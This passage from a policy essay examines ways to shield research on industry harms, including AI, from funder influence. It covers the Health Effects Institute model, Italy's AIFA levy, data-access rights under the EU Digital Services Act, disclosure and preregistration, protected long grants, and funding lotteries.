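The firewall also cannot make a regulator use the evidence. In January 2026 the EPA stopped assigning a monetary value to the health benefits of reducing fine-particle pollution, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The agency said its earlier figures had given the public more confidence than the science could support.

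An AI institute that followed this model would need stricter terms than the Alignment Project, whose partners may consider funding larger projects themselves. It would also need data. Harvard and the American Cancer Society shared their data, but an AI company might not.

### Italy's levy on drug promotion

Italy requires pharmaceutical companies to fund independent research, whereas the Health Effects Institute relies on companies that are willing to pay. Since 2005 the Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA) has funded independent drug research from a charge on pharmaceutical companies' promotional spending, originally 5%. AIFA's *Self-certification and 7% contribution* (2025) set the charge at 7% of promotional spending in 2024, excluding staff costs. Companies report the amount themselves.

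Because AIFA, the Italian medicines agency, awards the grants and companies cannot stop paying when they dislike a result, the agency can fund comparisons that companies have little reason to make. One trial randomly assigned 251 patients with severe haemophilia to a clotting factor made either from human plasma or by genetic engineering. Patients on the engineered product, which is far more expensive, developed antibodies against the treatment at nearly twice the rate of those on the plasma product.

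*Italian program for independent research on drugs* (Traversa, Masiero and colleagues, 2016) followed up 62 projects on rare diseases that AIFA had approved between 2005 and 2007. By late 2015, 39 had led to a published paper. Four papers reported possible breakthroughs, six confirmed an existing treatment and six found evidence against one. At least one project led directly to a regulatory decision, when AIFA allowed the health service to provide low-dose rituximab for a rare complication of hepatitis C. These are respectable results, but the study did not compare them with what ordinary grants would have achieved with the same money.

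The levy did not protect the programme from politics. By 2016 the programme was on hold, partly because of scepticism about independent research. The law required companies to pay but evidently did not require AIFA to keep issuing calls for proposals. AIFA later resumed the calls and had supported 282 studies by 2018, according to De Paola, Galliccia and colleagues (2026), in *Rare disease clinical trials in Italy (2022–May 2026)*. It offered another €17.8 million in 2025, but non-commercial trials of treatments for rare diseases have still been declining in Italy.

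A levy does not remove the government's own interests. AIFA also decides which drugs the health service pays for, so it may benefit from evidence that a cheap treatment works. It has invited outsiders to propose research areas, which gives them some influence, but the agency still makes the final choice.

Not all proposals to tax AI companies are meant to fund research. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue from using AI models, but he spoke of redistributing the money. A closer parallel is the 0.5% levy on social media companies' profits that a group of British MPs and peers recommended in 2019 to pay for research and education, among other things. Britain already has a levy on gambling companies, with a fifth of the proceeds meant for research through UKRI, so a mechanism for an AI levy exists there.

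The rate could be very low. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024. They put US federal grants for misinformation research at $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration, or about $67 million a year. A charge of just over 0.15% on Meta's 2024 research spending alone would have raised that annual amount. Companies would probably pass some of the cost on to customers. Revenue seems a better basis for the charge, because charging research spending might discourage useful research.

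### A legal right to data

Money from a levy would not give researchers access to a company's records. They have often relied on access that companies can withdraw or restrict. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how X told some researchers to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Platforms also commonly require researchers to delete any post the platform has since removed. Researchers who follow this rule will underestimate how much harmful material users saw.

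Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, gives researchers a right to some of this data. It covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Qualified researchers can get publicly accessible data, such as the number of people who reacted to a public post. They can also apply for internal data, but only to study serious risks to society, such as harm to children or elections, or the measures companies take to reduce those risks.

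Researchers who want internal data apply to a national regulator. For many large platforms this is Ireland's, because the companies have their European headquarters there. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, say who is funding the work, show that they can protect the data and promise to publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, for example because the request would expose trade secrets. If it does, it must suggest another way to provide what the researchers need, and the regulator decides whether to change the request.

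The European Commission's detailed rules for these applications took effect on 29 October 2025. They also require companies to publish an overview of the data they hold, so researchers have a better idea of what to ask for.

The right to request data can stop a company from restricting what researchers ask, which neither pooled funding nor a levy can do. Meta could bar the four laboratories studying teenagers from asking which content the teenagers saw, but under Article 40, researchers could ask a regulator to order the release of that information. The company still prepares the data, however, and outsiders may have nothing to check it against. Bak-Coleman and colleagues fear that the delays and missing records of Social Science One could recur. Regulators also need enough staff to judge applications, and sharing internal data creates risks to users' privacy.

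The case for Article 40 rests more on its design than on its results. Two days before the new rules took effect, Bak-Coleman and colleagues wrote that Article 40's effectiveness remained to be seen. By late 2026 the route to internal data had been open for only about a year, which is little time to apply, receive data and publish a study. The number of applications that produced usable data, and how long they took, would be a better early measure than the number of papers.

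Early enforcement concerned public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain such data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for the same kind of failure. These cases suggest that some companies will resist even the easier part of the law, and that the Commission is prepared to act.

Researchers have no equivalent right to study AI models. Article 40 applies to a chatbot only if it is part of a large platform or search engine that the Commission has designated. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models, with help from independent experts it appoints. But neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 gives academics a right to request information for their own studies, such as how a model was trained or how its users behave.

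### Disclosure and registration

Disclosure is a much cheaper safeguard. It lets readers take a company's funding into account, though it doesn't stop the company from funding anyone. It works only if researchers report their ties, and many in this field do not. Using Meta's research blog, Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand people who had received funding or fellowships from the company. In a database of academic work, they found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding.

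These figures do not give a rate of non-disclosure, because one is a count of people and the other a count of papers, and a student with a fellowship might publish nothing or five papers. The later study of 295 prominent social media papers is stronger evidence, because it checked disclosures against public records. Some researchers thanked a company for money and then declared no competing interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues attribute this mostly to lax norms, not deliberate concealment.

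One recommendation is for journals to ask authors, reviewers and editors repeatedly about past funding, collaboration and special access to data, and to record the answers in a shared database. Journals could retract papers whose authors hid any of these ties. Retraction would be harsh on someone who forgot a small grant, so the database might prevent more problems than it creates, and public funders could use it too.

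Registration commits researchers to a plan in advance, which makes it harder for them to drop an unwelcome result or change the method to get a better one. Medicine has built public registries of clinical trials for this reason, but journals that publish technology research seldom require registration.

A company can get round preregistration by analysing its data privately, seeing which design gives a reassuring answer and only then registering the study with academic partners. Even a "registered report", which a journal agrees to publish before seeing the results, offers little protection if the company already knows them. Researchers can also depart from the registered plan. One paper from Meta's 2020 election project disclosed about three dozen departures. Disclosing them was honest, but each departure gave the researchers another choice to make.

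Registration can also put independent researchers at a disadvantage. They often have to reuse existing data, and some advocates of registration think researchers shouldn't register studies of data they have already seen. If reviewers treat all unregistered work as merely exploratory, they may trust a company's registered experiment over an outsider's equally careful study.

A stronger rule would cover the company's experiments as well as the academics' papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to disclose which experiments they run on people, even if the results stay private. Outsiders could then see how many studies went unpublished. Forcing companies to publish every result would reveal more, but might discourage them from looking for harm.

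### Longer grants and protection from ministers

Those measures mainly target companies. A government can influence researchers just by making them apply for new money too often. In the Italian programme, the median time from signing a contract to publishing the results was 74 months. Clinical trials are slower than most studies of software, but a three-year grant such as CAISA's would have ended well before the typical Italian project published its results. Researchers on short grants may be asking a ministry for more money while preparing to criticise it.

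A longer grant reduces that pressure, but it ties up money in a project that may disappoint and leaves less for newcomers. A review halfway through could limit the waste, provided scientists outside the ministry carry it out and judge the quality of the work rather than its conclusions.

A long grant doesn't protect a researcher if the government can cancel it, as NSF did with hundreds of awards. A firmer agreement would allow termination only for reasons such as fraud, serious failure to do the work or a lack of money from parliament. The funder would have to explain what was wrong with the particular project and let the researcher appeal to somebody outside the agency before payments stopped. The American court cases show why the timing matters, because a researcher who wins after a year may already have lost her staff.

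Such terms would still let an elected government change its priorities for new grants. They would slow the government's response to a genuine mistake, and a legislature could repeal them. There is little direct evidence of how well they would work.

### Spreading money across methods

A public funder can also repeat a company's bias by rewarding researchers for output that company money made possible. It could limit this by giving less weight to the number of past papers, or by ignoring papers that a company paid for. The second option works only if researchers disclose company funding.

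Another option is a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject weak proposals and the funder then draws lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some exploratory grants this way since 2013. In simulations by Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, random public funding made it harder for a company to mislead scientists. But a lottery will sometimes pass over the best proposal, and it cannot fund a method that nobody has proposed.

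A funder can pay several teams to study the same question. The Health Effects Institute chose three teams to study whether very low levels of air pollution were harmful. They examined data on 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans. If such teams agree, critics will find it harder to blame the result on one group's methods or one country's records. If they disagree, a regulator at least learns that the answer depends on how researchers study the question.

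A funder could pay one team to test AI hiring software on invented applications and another to follow real applicants. This costs more than a single study, and the safeguard works only if the methods differ. Two teams that rely on data from the same company might repeat the same error.

### What strict separation would lose

Excluding companies altogether would deprive researchers of the data, practical knowledge and quick uptake that partnerships can bring. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who are among the sharpest critics of industry influence, reject complete separation for these reasons.

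The Health Effects Institute has a good way to keep the expertise of interested parties. It takes their advice but does not let them choose the scientists or approve the results. An AI programme could consult a developer's engineers in the same way and publish their advice, so that others could see which of it the researchers accepted.

Lost access to data is harder to make up for. The most direct answer is a legal right to the data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest secure facilities, or "clean rooms", where researchers approved by an independent board could analyse sensitive records without taking copies away. An intermediary like the Health Effects Institute could run one for AI companies, much as it let Krewski's team check Harvard's findings without making the participants' records public.

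Even if a law required a developer to hand over records, researchers would still need some cooperation, because it is much harder to make an engineer explain an odd result or mention a better test. Where that help is essential, a joint project with the company may be the only practical choice. Its terms can still guarantee the researchers' right to publish, require the company to report any changes to the product during the study, and let another team check the data.
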